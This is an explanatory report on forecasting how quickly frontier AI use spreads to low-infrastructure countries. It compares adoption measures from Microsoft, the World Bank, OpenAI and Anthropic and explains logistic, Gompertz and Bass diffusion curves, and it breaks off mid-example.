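# Forecasting how quickly frontier AI reaches low-infrastructure countries

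## What the forecast is about

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population or from country to country. A forecast of AI diffusion estimates how many people will use the most advanced AI, how heavily, and by when. This is hard to estimate for low-infrastructure countries, where a large share of people lack reliable electricity, internet access or a capable device, and where there is little computing power. Data on these countries are scarce, and most AI statistics are grouped by income, so forecasters often have to use figures for low-income and lower-middle-income countries instead.

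Earlier technologies took decades to spread from high-income to lower-income countries. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) estimates that high-income countries began using the steam engine about 80 years before lower-income countries adopted it widely. The gap was about 40 years for electricity and about 20 for computers and the internet. ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022, drew half of its traffic from middle-income countries within six months. This comparison somewhat overstates how much faster ChatGPT spread, because the older figures measure the time until wide adoption in lower-income countries, while the ChatGPT figure measures traffic from middle-income countries, where most of the world's people live. In April 2026, the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) put low-income countries' share of ChatGPT use below one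 percent.

### Frontier models and the three routes

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models that exist at a given date. In 2026 these include the newest models in Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini families. These general-purpose systems write text and computer code, answer expert questions, interpret images and, as "agents", carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The World Bank distinguishes between adopting existing AI tools, adapting them to local needs and advancing the frontier, and considers advancing the frontier unrealistic for most developing countries in the near future. Frontier AI therefore reaches a low-infrastructure country when people there get access to models built elsewhere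 and learn to use them.

What counts as frontier AI depends on the date, so the target of the forecast changes over time. In late 2022, it cost about $20 to process a million tokens (fragments of text, the unit providers charge by) with a model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT. Two years later it cost $0.07. Forecasting when a country will have ChatGPT's 2022 abilities is therefore different from forecasting when it will have the best AI available at the time, and the answers could be many years apart.

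Most people use frontier models through a chatbot on a phone. The chatbot relies on a hosted model, which runs in its provider's data centre and is used over the internet. The World Bank describes a maize farmer in Brazil who photographs a diseased plant and sends the picture with a question. Her request may cross an ocean by cable to the data centre, which does the heavy computing and uses the electricity for it. She needs a smartphone, electricity to charge it, a signal, money for data, and a language that the model handles well. The World Bank adds training to this list for a health worker using a diagnostic app.

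Text takes very little bandwidth. *Introducing Large Language Models as the Next Challenging Internet Traffic Source* (Koneva, García Navarro and colleagues, 2025) measured an average of about 7.6 kilobytes for a prompt and its answer together, or some 130 exchanges per megabyte. Real applications send more. *MINT* (Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues, 2026), a study of network traffic from AI services, observed that a chatbot in a browser opens several connections at once and makes extra exchanges for the same prompt. *GenAI's impact on network data traffic today* (Ericsson, 2025) estimated from one week of traffic on one operator's network that users of the Gemini app consumed about 2 megabytes a month each, against 504 megabytes for users of a video generator. The network served a rich market, and the Gemini average includes many people who hardly open the app, because it comes pre-installed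 on Android phones. Still, the average smartphone is on course to carry about 25 gigabytes a month by the end of 2026, according to *Ericsson's Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* (IEEE Techblog, 2026), and a text chatbot uses a tiny fraction of that.

Pictures are more of a problem. The farmer has to upload the photograph, while about 90% of mobile traffic is downloads. The upload link is already weak near the edge of a mast's range, where many rural users live.

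The same models also reach a country through paid programming interfaces, which let developers' software send data to a hosted model and receive the result. The public sees only the finished product. In a hypothetical example from the World Bank, a software developer in São Paulo builds an application that identifies crop diseases. She writes code with help from one company's AI, builds on another company's model and rents servers from a cloud provider. She needs a computer, steady power, a way to pay foreign suppliers and the ability to program, although AI coding assistants have made programming easier. She also needs a stable internet connection. When Nguyen and colleagues gave a coding agent a single request, it sent 24 prompts of its own over 15 minutes. Apart from one large download, the replies contained little data, so a connection that keeps dropping would probably hurt this kind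 of work more than a slow one.

Local developers can correct faults in foreign products. The World Bank reports that an AI tool used in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had been trained on data from high-income countries and reproduced their medical practices. Developers can also take on most of the technical burden, so that users may need only a basic phone. Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana, works by text message over weak networks. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a year of learning, at a cost of about five dollars each. That is a striking result for a narrow service, but we can infer little from it about whether a frontier model's more demanding abilities, such as programming unsupervised for fifteen minutes, would be useful to someone who has only text messages.

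The remaining route is to run an open-weight model without the provider's data centre. Anyone can download such a model's parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training, and run it on their own hardware. Examples are DeepSeek, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Once downloaded, the model can work offline, but it needs a suitable machine and someone to maintain it. Larger models need more powerful machines. Nuru, a small model for diagnosing diseased leaves, runs on a phone without a connection and did better than agricultural extension officers at that one task. Nguyen and colleagues ran a compressed version of a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters on an Nvidia DGX Spark, a desktop machine. Serving a whole country takes a data centre, and low-income countries host less than 0.1 percent of the world's co-location capacity (space in data centres that many customers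 share), according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025).

Open-weight models also tend to trail the frontier. The capability lag is the time between a frontier model first showing an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Anyone who relies only on open-weight models gets the frontier's abilities at least that much later.

| What the user or developer needs | Chatbot on a phone | Paid programming interface | Open-weight model on local machines |
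|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Enough to charge a phone | Steady supply for office computers | Steady supply for the machine that runs the model |
| Bandwidth | Kilobytes per text exchange, far more for pictures | Modest volume, stable connection | One large download, then none |
| Hardware | Usually a smartphone | Laptops and rented servers | Anything from a phone to a data centre, by model size |
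| Money | Mobile data, perhaps a subscription | A fee that grows with use | The machine, bought in advance, and its power |
| Skill | A language the model handles, and some judgement of its answers | Programming | Programming, plus upkeep of model and hardware |

### The shape of adoption

The share of people who use a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. Few people adopt it at first, when it is expensive and unfamiliar and nobody nearby can show them how it works. Growth speeds up as users multiply and prices fall, then slows once most of the people who are able and willing to adopt have done so, and the curve levels off at a ceiling. Countries can differ in when the curve starts, how steeply it rises and how high its ceiling is. Weak infrastructure can affect any of the three, but its effect on the ceiling is the easiest to miss, because the early part of the curve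 looks much the same whether it will level off at 20 percent or 80 percent.

Leapfrogging means adopting a newer technology without first building the older one it replaces. Many African countries did this when mobile phones spread to places that landlines had never reached. The World Bank expects small, cheap AI tools to allow something similar, though it is debatable how closely the two cases compare.

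### Who needs the forecast

Development planners have to commit money years ahead. A ministry that wants to advise farmers can pay now for a voice service on basic phones or for a smartphone app that reaches fewer farmers at first. The better choice depends on how quickly smartphones, mobile signal and the habit of using them will spread. In the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), its chief economist, Indermit Gill, argues that poor countries do not need large models or big data centres but must act quickly. By mid-2026, more than 80 countries had published national AI strategies, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have done so.

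Companies need to know where customers will be and how much capacity to build. In 2019 Ericsson, which sells mobile network equipment, forecast the mobile market in 2025. Its forecast for smartphone subscriptions was within one percent of the actual number. It expected the average phone to use 24 gigabytes of data a month, but the actual figure was 22, and total mobile data traffic was 9 percent below the forecast. These errors are small for a six-year forecast, but they suggest that it is easier to predict how many people will have a technology than how much they will use it.

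Governments worried about misuse ask about proliferation, in which more states, groups or individuals gain a capability that can cause serious harm. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyber operations. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Open-weight models give poorly resourced researchers and firms capabilities they could not otherwise afford. Their openness also worries these governments, because nobody can recall a model after its release and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model.

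### Why a single arrival date is meaningless

These three audiences want different dates. The first use of a frontier model in a country requires only one student with a laptop and an internet connection. Economists define the adoption lag as the time between a technology's first use anywhere and its first use in a given country. For a hosted chatbot, this lag can shrink to days if the company offers its service in that country, so it is now of almost no use to planners.

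A technology is in common use when a substantial share of people have adopted it. The adoption rate measures this as the share of a stated population that used the technology in a stated period. People can check a forecast afterwards only if it states the share, the population and the period. The Microsoft *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) estimated that 15.4 percent of working-age people in the Global South used AI in early 2026, compared with 27.5 percent in the North.

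Intensive use comes later, and possibly much later. Intensity is how much adopters use a technology and how demanding their tasks are. An adoption rate counts a pupil who asks one homework question a month the same as a firm whose agents write code all day. The World Bank and Microsoft both sometimes write "intensity of use" when they mean the share of people who use AI at all. History suggests that the delay can be long. Factories had to redesign their layouts before electric power helped them much, and businesses took years to rearrange their work around computers.

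Dangerous use begins when some group has both a model able to help with serious harm and the competence to exploit it, and neither condition depends on what the average person does. Such a group could exist in a country where one adult in a hundred uses a chatbot. It could also target that country from abroad, in which case the country's own adoption rate is irrelevant. Dangerous use may well come before common use, so a forecast that gives only the year in which half the population will be using AI would badly mislead a security ministry.

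### What governs the speed

Accounts of AI diffusion usually name four factors: compute access (whether people can use the processing power that models need), connectivity, language coverage and price. The World Bank instead lists "Four Cs", which are connectivity, compute, context and competency. Context includes local languages and data, and price appears only as the affordability of an internet connection. The Microsoft *AI Diffusion Report* treats electricity, connectivity and computing as foundations, and estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. It also finds that, even after adjusting for income and internet access, adoption is lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where the dominant languages are low-resource, meaning that they have little digital text or speech for training AI.

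How much each factor matters depends on the route. A shortage of local compute hardly affects a farmer using a chatbot, but it may be decisive for a university that wants to run its own model. Skill belongs with the usual four factors. Fewer than 5 percent of people in low-income countries have basic digital skills, compared with 66 percent in high-income ones. Skill is one part of what economists call absorptive capacity, the skills, money and organisation that turn access to a technology into effective use. All these factors tend to improve together as a country grows richer, so it is hard to tell how much of any gap is due to language, for example, and how much to income.

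The forecaster therefore first chooses the quantity to predict and finds its current level. The forecaster then chooses a diffusion model, a formula for the S-curve, and backtests it by fitting it to data up to a past date and scoring its forecast against what then happened. The data for this come from mobile telephony and mobile money (payment by phone). The next step is to estimate how much poor access to electricity, the internet and devices holds back adoption, followed by the effects of compute access and open-weight model releases, then price, and finally language, income and kinds of work together. Combining these estimates gives a probabilistic forecast that can be scored against later events. Nigeria to 2030 is a suitable case, partly because the World Bank has surveyed 777 Nigerian firms about their use of AI. The forecaster considers what the predicted spread implies for proliferation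 last, because the answer depends on the capability lag and on who has the skill to do harm, as well as on the number of users.

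## Choosing what to measure, and where it stands now

Published figures for AI use in Kenya differ by a factor of eleven. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) reports both figures, 97.5 percent and 8.7 percent. The high figure comes from the market research firm GWI, which asked adults who were already online whether they had used any AI tool in the past month. The low one is Microsoft's estimate of the share of all Kenyans aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, meaning a chatbot or another tool that produces text or images. Both could be roughly right because they measure different things, but a forecast that combines the starting level from one with the growth rate from the other would be meaningless. Forecasters therefore have to choose a measure before they start modelling.

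### How each measure is built

Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain the method behind Microsoft's figures in *Measuring AI Diffusion*. They start with Windows computers whose users let the company collect diagnostic data. They drop anyone with less than 90 minutes of use in a month, because occasional users would pull the figure down. They then calculate the share of the rest who visited any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. Where unusually few users agree to share data, they blend the local figure with the global average. In a country with half the usual opt-in rate, the two count equally.

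Most people in low-infrastructure countries have no Windows computer, so the researchers make two corrections. They estimate the number of PCs and tablets per working-age person and rescale it so that the country with the fewest gets a factor of 0.1 and the best-equipped countries get about 1. Multiplying the Windows figure by this factor gives *d*, the share of working-age people who use AI on a computer. They then multiply *d* by *m*, the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic in that country, to get the share who use AI on a phone. Some people do both, so they subtract an overlap, assuming that use on one device is independent of use on the other:

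AI user share = *d* + *md* − *md*²

The lower limit of 0.1 strongly affects estimates for the poorest countries. Suppose that one in five active Windows users in such a country uses AI and that phones generate three times as much web traffic as computers. Then *d* is 20 percent of 0.1, or 2 percent, the phone share is 6 percent, and the final estimate is 7.9 percent. If only 3 percent of working-age people actually have a computer, the same calculation without the lower limit gives 2.4 percent. Misra and colleagues added the limit because very poor countries would otherwise get unrealistically low estimates, which is a fair worry. But an estimate of 7 or 8 percent for a country with hardly any computers depends heavily on this assumption.

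Many of the poorest countries also have no estimate of their own. The researchers pooled countries with too little traffic, or fewer than two million people, into regions, and only 111 of the 147 economies had individual estimates in 2025. Nigeria, Ghana, Benin, Mali and Niger all had the same figure, 8.71 percent, which was almost certainly a West African average. Burundi, Eritrea and Ethiopia shared 6.37 percent. A forecaster cannot use these figures to compare Nigeria with Ghana, or to see whether a national policy worked.

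Anthropic instead uses an index that divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people. A country with 2 percent of those people and 0.4 percent of the use scores 0.2, and a country that uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population scores 1. Because the index is relative, it stays the same if use doubles everywhere. It also covers only Claude, whose site had an estimated 37 million visitors in February 2026, compared with 460 million for ChatGPT's (Similarweb data, cited in Kemp 2026). In a small, poor country, the index may therefore reflect the habits of a few programmers.

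OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) ranks countries by messages per person. It counts messages on the free and paid consumer plans, but not business accounts, education accounts or Codex, the company's coding agent. A country can rank high because many people use ChatGPT or because a few people use it heavily, and the rank doesn't show which.

The World Bank has measured AI use by dividing traffic to ChatGPT's website by the number of internet users. This leaves out people who are offline, about a third of the world's population. Misra and colleagues point out that the method put Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis at the top of the ranking, probably because a few heavy users can dominate the traffic of a tiny country. The World Bank's firm surveys, such as the one in Nigeria, avoid that problem and can show what businesses use AI for. But they leave out people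 who use AI outside a firm, and a survey of a few hundred firms will rarely be repeated every quarter.

### The latest figures

Microsoft's series is the most regular. Its latest update, covering the second quarter of 2026, came out on 21 September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The new averages come from RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site, and the earlier ones from Microsoft. The last two columns give the gap in percentage points and the Northern rate divided by the Southern one.

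| Period | Global North | Global South | World | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The Southern average is a poor guide to low-infrastructure countries because it includes much better connected ones. South Africa was at 23.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to the news site iAfrica, while Nigeria was at 10.1 percent, Kenya at 8.7, and Uganda, Tanzania and Ethiopia below 8.

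Microsoft probably undercounts AI users worldwide. About 65 percent of the world's 8.28 billion people are of working age, so Microsoft's figure of 17.8 percent comes to about 950 million users in early 2026. Kemp estimated that ChatGPT alone had about 1.15 billion monthly users in February 2026, almost none of them in China. The two counts differ somewhat in what they cover, since ChatGPT's total includes people under 15 and over 64 and may count some people twice.

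China provides a second check. Misra and colleagues estimated a little over 195 million AI users there in mid-2025. Official Chinese survey data that Kemp cites imply about 250 million at the end of 2024 and about 600 million a year later, 86 percent of whom used mobile apps. Misra and colleagues warn that their data on China are incomplete, but a method that starts from desktop computers seems likely to miss many people who only use AI on their phones. In the poorest countries, this error lowers the estimates while the lower limit of 0.1 raises them, and no published data show which effect is larger.

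### Why the World Bank and Microsoft disagree

In April 2025, the World Bank estimated that about 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 percent in low-income countries. That is a ratio of about 36, whereas Microsoft's ratio between the Global North and South was 1.75.

Much of the difference comes from the country groups. The World Bank's low-income group is the poorest 25 or so countries, whereas the Global South also includes India and most of Latin America. The two sources also give different figures for the same countries. Microsoft's figures for Mozambique, Niger and Burundi, all low-income, were between 6 and 9 percent of working-age people. The World Bank measures use as a share of internet users, which should make its figures higher than Microsoft's, since people who are offline cannot use ChatGPT. But about 27 percent of people in low-income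 countries are online, so the World Bank's 0.7 percent of internet users is about 0.2 percent of everyone. Microsoft's figures are more than twenty times higher.

Three differences in method probably explain the gap between the two estimates. The World Bank measured one product, while Microsoft measured 19 services. The World Bank also measured website visits, although Kemp notes that Similarweb's data suggest most ChatGPT activity takes place in the mobile app. And Microsoft's lower limit and regional averages raise its figures for countries with few computers. The World Bank's number is therefore probably too low as an estimate of all AI use in poor countries, and Microsoft's may well be too high. The true rate could be almost anywhere between them, so forecasts have a very uncertain starting point.

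The Kenyan figures are easier to reconcile. In 2025, Misra and colleagues put AI use at 7.8 percent of working-age Kenyans but 21.7 percent of those with internet access. Applying the same conversion to the 2026 figure of 8.7 percent gives about 24 percent. Most of the remaining gap to 97.5 percent comes from GWI's broader question, which counts AI features inside programs such as Microsoft Office and Canva. Worldwide, 81.2 percent of GWI's respondents had used some form of AI in the past month, but only 31.2 percent had used ChatGPT. In Ghana, 31.9 percent of internet users aged 16 to 24 had used ChatGPT. That is much closer to Microsoft's figure of 12.7 percent for all connected Ghanaians, considering that young people use AI more and that Microsoft's figure is a regional one.

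Dividing by internet users can also make demand for AI look stronger than it is. Misra and colleagues took the 15 countries with the lowest internet access among those with their own estimates of AI use. On average, 23 percent of internet users there used AI, compared with 20 percent elsewhere, and the researchers concluded that the main obstacle was access rather than lack of demand. Google searches for ChatGPT, which were unusually common in Nepal and Pakistan, gave this some support. The conclusion is plausible, but the calculation can produce misleading figures. In the same dataset, 55 percent of internet users in Burundi appear to use AI, more than in Norway, because the calculation divides an East African average by Burundi's own very low rate of internet access. Even where the figures are sound, the first people online in a poor country tend to be richer and better educated than those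 who follow. Misra and colleagues accept that newcomers may take up AI more slowly, so forecasters should not assume that the 23 percent will hold as access spreads.

### Is the gap widening or narrowing?

The companies appear to contradict one another. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) describes a widening divide, which has grown in every update since. OpenAI has reported that ChatGPT grew fastest, in relative terms, in less developed countries. Anthropic has found no sign that countries with low Claude use are catching up.

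Such findings can all be true at once. If adoption rises from 30 to 36 percent in a rich country and from 2 to 4 percent in a poor one, use grows by a fifth in the rich country and doubles in the poor one. The ratio falls from 15 to 9, but the gap widens from 28 to 32 percentage points. Reporting only the growth rates or only the gap in points leaves out part of what happened.

This does not explain Microsoft's figures, however. Between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, adoption grew by 26 percent in the North and 24 percent in the South. The South therefore fell slightly further behind in relative terms too, with the North-South ratio rising from 1.75 to 1.78. In the latest quarter the South grew slightly faster, by 5.2 percent against 4.7, but a difference this small could come from rounding. At most, the series supports the conclusion that the ratio has hardly changed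 in a year.

If the South were on the same S-shaped curve as the North but some years behind, we would expect a constant ratio and a widening gap. Early in the curve, both groups grow by similar percentages, so the group with the higher share of users adds more percentage points. The gap would narrow only after the North's growth slowed. A widening gap in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that poor countries will stay behind for good, and equally weak evidence that they will catch up, since the pattern would look the same at this stage if adoption in the South eventually levelled off at a lower share.

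The South gained 3.1 points in a little over a year. At that pace it would reach 22.9 percent, the North's level in early 2025, around late 2028, which gives a rough delay of about three and a half years. The delay will be shorter if the South's growth speeds up, as it normally would on the steep part of an S-curve.

The products, dates and countries behind the figures also differ. ChatGPT had very few users in the poorest countries when OpenAI began tracking growth, and growth from a tiny base is usually fast. By 2025, when Microsoft's series starts, some of that early surge was over. OpenAI's consumer data omit business accounts and Codex. These are probably more common in rich countries, so leaving them out would make poor countries appear to catch up faster than they do. Anthropic's product attracts more professional users, which would have the opposite effect.

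The results also depend on which countries are counted. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, where a rival service, DeepSeek, became popular in January 2025. Misra and colleagues estimated that China's AI user share then rose from 8 to 20 percent within months. ChatGPT's figures leave out this rise. Totals for the South that include China count it, which may hide slower growth elsewhere in the South.

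OpenAI's rankings need particular care to interpret. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, Haiti climbed nine places in the ranking of messages per person, Tanzania climbed six to 96th, and Papua New Guinea rose from 109th to 104th. But Japan climbed eight places and Austria four, so the fastest climbers were not all poor countries. The increase in messages needed to climb one place also varies. If countries near the bottom are close together, a small increase is enough to overtake several of them. OpenAI cautions that the changes show relative movement rather than total usage.

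Microsoft's data show different trends among countries in the Global South. Up to early 2026, AI use grew by 31 percent in Laos and 25 percent in Cambodia, compared with 19 percent in the United States, 16 percent in Nigeria and 11 percent in Kenya. Laos and Cambodia were therefore catching up with the United States in relative terms, but Nigeria and Kenya were not. Laos's gain was still less than two percentage points, compared with more than eleven in South Korea.

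For low-infrastructure countries, the evidence therefore favours Anthropic's and Microsoft's view over the more hopeful reading of OpenAI's. Consumer use of ChatGPT has probably grown faster there than in rich countries, from a very low start, but no source shows that AI use as a whole is catching up. A forecast for such a country should start by assuming a roughly constant ratio between its AI use and that of rich countries, and should predict faster progress only for a reason specific to that country.

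### How heavily people use AI

All of these comparisons could miss a larger gap in total use per person. OpenAI has estimated that the intensity of use differs about threefold between leading and lagging countries. If the share of people who use ChatGPT is half as high in one country as in another, and each user sends a third as many messages, then messages per person are a sixth as high. The adoption rate would show only the twofold difference in the share of people using it.

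Even messages are an imperfect unit, because one request can start an agent that works for an hour while another asks for a single fact. Agent use, the most intensive kind, also grows fastest where programmers already work. Microsoft counted 2.3 million code contributions associated with AI agents in March 2026, up from 83,000 ten months earlier. Counts of chatbot users capture little of this activity, and OpenAI's ChatGPT figures omit it entirely because they exclude Codex.

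None of these measures shows which model someone used, which is a more basic problem for a forecast about frontier AI. OpenAI combines messages from its free and most expensive plans, and Microsoft's list of services runs from Claude to Character.ai, a site for chatting with invented characters. The adoption rate for the best models alone must be lower than the published figures, perhaps by a lot in countries where few people can pay. The companies know which model answers each request, but they do not include that data in these series.

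### Use that the measures do not count

People in low-infrastructure countries often share phones and computers. If a family uses one phone to ask a chatbot about a sick child and a school assignment, the provider records one account. Microsoft's method counts active devices, so it doesn't measure how many people use each one. Surveys can count these users if the interviewer asks each member of the household.

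Virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, cause the opposite kind of error. Someone who uses a VPN to reach a service blocked at home is counted in the country where the VPN's server is. The effect could be large for small countries that host many VPN servers and for countries where the government or AI providers restrict access.

AI inside messaging apps may be the biggest omission. GWI found that 93.6 percent of online adults use messaging services such as WhatsApp, and a chatbot built into one of these apps needs no separate download or account. Microsoft looks for visits to Meta's AI website on Windows computers, but this misses what people type to an assistant on their phones. Tools that work by text message, like Ghana's mathematics tutor, are also missing. The model's provider receives requests from a developer's server, possibly in another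 country, rather than from the pupils. These tools serve people with basic phones, so the error is probably largest in low-infrastructure countries.

### Matching the measure to the question

The forecaster should start with the decision that the forecast will inform, because it determines which people to count and what kind of use matters. The forecaster should settle both before looking for a published series that comes close to measuring them.

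| Question | Measure to use | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| What share of a country's adults will use AI at all? | Microsoft's share of working-age people | Pooled figures and the lower limit in the poorest countries |
| Will a farm advice app reach its intended users? | A household survey that includes people who are offline | Costly, so rarely repeated |
| How much demand will a provider face? | Messages or computing use per person | Mixes the number of users with how much each one does |
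| Is a country catching up with the rest of the world? | The gap in points and the ratio, from one series | Either alone can mislead |
| Could people there carry out demanding or dangerous tasks? | Heavy use of the strongest models, by skilled people | No public series measures it |

The starting level, the growth rate and the figure that will later settle the forecast should all come from the same source. If nobody publishes the quantity in question, the forecaster can predict the nearest published series and state separately how it would translate into that quantity. For Nigeria, that series is Microsoft's, which gives 10.1 percent for early 2026. The forecast also has to state how the question will be handled if Microsoft replaces a regional average with an estimate for Nigeria alone, because that change could move the figure more than a year of real growth would.

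## Choosing a diffusion model

A diffusion model fits a curve to a few past adoption figures and extends it years ahead. Forecasters mostly use the logistic, Gompertz or Bass curve. All three are S-shaped and can fit the same early data closely, but growth slows at different points in each, so their ten-year forecasts can differ widely.

In the formulas below, *y* is the adoption rate, *t* is time in years, *K* is the ceiling, and d*y*/d*t* is the speed at which adoption is rising. The natural logarithm is written ln, and exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*.

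### The logistic, Gompertz and Bass curves

The mathematician Pierre Verhulst devised the logistic curve to describe population growth. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches used it to trace the spread of hybrid corn in the American Midwest, as Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) recount in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* The curve follows from one assumption about growth:

d*y*/d*t* = *r* *y* (1 − *y*/*K*)

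*y* = *K* / (1 + exp(−*r*(*t* − *h*)))

The growth rate *r* sets how fast adoption grows in the early years. If *r* is 0.5, the number of users rises by about 65 percent a year while there are still few. The date *h* is when adoption reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest, and the slowdown afterwards mirrors the earlier acceleration. The logistic curve suits a technology that spreads by contact, like an infection, with each user bringing in others at a steady rate until few people are left to persuade.

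The Gompertz curve is lopsided:

d*y*/d*t* = *c* *y* ln(*K*/*y*)

*y* = *K* exp(−*b* exp(−*c t*))

Growth peaks when adoption is at about 37 percent of the ceiling, then tails off slowly. The displacement *b* measures how far adoption still has to go at time zero, and *c* is the rate at which growth dies away. This shape suits a technology that the keenest people adopt quickly and others much later. It is plausible for AI in a country where students and office workers in the cities already have phones and data, while most other people still lack a signal or a handset.

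Diffusion curves with the same start and end points can give different figures for the years in between. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) fitted several curves through the same two points, 10,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and a billion in 2050, and compared the intervening years with a Morgan Stanley scenario. On a logarithmic scale, the Gompertz curve's typical error against the scenario was less than half the logistic curve's. The scenario is itself a forecast, so this isn't evidence of how robots will spread, but the choice of curve would matter a great deal to a planner who needs a figure for 2035.

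The Bass model, which dates from 1969, adds a second reason to adopt:

d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *q F*)(1 − *F*), with *y* = *m F*

*F* = (1 − exp(−(*p* + *q*)*t*)) / (1 + (*q*/*p*) exp(−(*p* + *q*)*t*))

Here *F* is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, and *m*, the market potential, is the same as the ceiling. The coefficient of innovation, *p*, covers people who adopt without prompting from other users, for example because of an advertisement. The coefficient of imitation, *q*, covers those who follow people they know. Because of *p*, the Bass curve can start from zero users, which the logistic and Gompertz curves cannot.

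If *p* is zero, the Bass model becomes a logistic curve with *r* equal to *q*. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fitted both models to the adoption of household solar panels, got a value of *p* consistent with zero, and found that the two described the growth equally well. For AI, *p* may be above zero, since a phone maker or messaging company can put an assistant in front of millions of people at once. But *p* matters most in the first months after a launch, and hardly any data exist for that period in the poorest countries.

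### Arriving late and using little

These curves describe the share of people who use a technology at all, but they are much worse at describing how much people use it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies no longer follow a logistic curve once the data include intensity of use. One likely reason is that a share cannot pass 100 percent, while the number of phone calls or AI messages per person can keep rising.

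Economists therefore needed another way to compare countries. In *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption*, Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri plotted landline calls, relative to the size of the economy, for the United States, Australia, Japan, Malawi, Pakistan and Burkina Faso. The results looked like copies of a single curve, shifted sideways and up or down. A shift to the right means the telephone arrived later, and a shift down means the country used it less, even allowing for the late start.

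Fink and colleagues give the curve in a form like this:

log of use = *a* + *g t* + *s* ln(*t* − *τ* − *D*)

The year of invention is *τ* and the adoption lag is *D*, so the last bracket is the number of years since the technology reached the country. The height *a* reflects intensity, *g* is a steady trend, and *s* sets how sharply the curve bends. Doubling the time since arrival always adds the same amount, so the five years from year 5 to year 10 add as much as the twenty from year 20 to year 40. If the curve is still bending sharply, the technology must have arrived recently. This lets economists estimate when a technology arrived even if nobody recorded the date. After they adjust for the lag and national income, the remaining difference in height between countries is the difference in intensity.

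*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimated both adoption lags and how intensively countries used technologies, covering 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. The average lag was 42 years, and non-Western countries used a technology 47 percent as intensively as Western ones. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the estimates, lags differed tenfold and intensity eightfold.

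Over the two centuries, adoption lags in poor countries shrank towards those in rich ones, but the gap in intensity of use grew. Comin and Mestieri calculate that these two trends explain about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and non-Western countries from 1820 to 2000. Late adoption caused much of that growth in the nineteenth century, and low intensity caused much of it in the twentieth. For forecasting, this implies that a country that is only late will follow the leaders' path after a delay, while one with low intensity will level off below them.

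Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries' levels of use for a typical technology converged by about 4 percent a year. Comin and Mestieri compared technologies with each other and found that the gap that remains in the long run is larger for recent inventions than for those of 200 years ago. Both results can hold, because the gap for a single technology narrows for a time as late starters climb the steep part of the curve while the leaders are already on the flat part.

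The newest update, by Fink and colleagues, is a little more hopeful. It extends the data to 31 technologies, including recent digital and renewable energy ones. Lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Intensity in developing economies averaged 53 percent of the level in advanced ones, and it showed signs of converging for technologies invented after 2000. But those technologies have had at most 25 years to spread, so estimates of where they will level off are based on a short record.

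The World Bank draws on this research for its lags of about 80 years for steam, 40 for electricity and 20 for the internet. ChatGPT's lag looks far shorter, since middle-income countries accounted for half of its traffic within six months. The World Bank also measured how long each technology took to reach 3 percent of the population. Developing countries reached that level six years after high-income countries for the internet, and five months after for ChatGPT.

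That five-month figure is weak evidence about the poorest countries. By the World Bank's own estimate, only 0.7 percent of internet users in low-income countries used ChatGPT in April 2025, 29 months after its launch, so usage across these countries as a group was far below 3 percent of the population.

Firms in one country can catch up with those in another in adopting AI while still using it less intensively. In a survey of formal firms with at least five workers, fewer than 5 percent of those in Kenya and Nigeria used AI in 2022. By 2025 about 40 percent did, the same share as in the United States. But the World Bank finds wider gaps when it separates simple uses of AI from complex ones.

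### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Suppose that 5 percent of people in a country use AI today and that adoption follows a logistic curve with a growth rate of 0.5 a year. After two years, adoption will reach 9.5 percent if the ceiling is 20 percent and 11.9 percent if the ceiling is 60 percent. This 2.4-point difference is well within the error of the published estimates for poor countries. After ten years, adoption will reach 19.6 percent with the lower ceiling and 55.9 percent with the higher one.

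In practice the problem is worse, because nobody knows the growth rate either. The third row of this table combines the high ceiling with a slower growth rate, chosen so that its curve matches the low-ceiling curve in year two.

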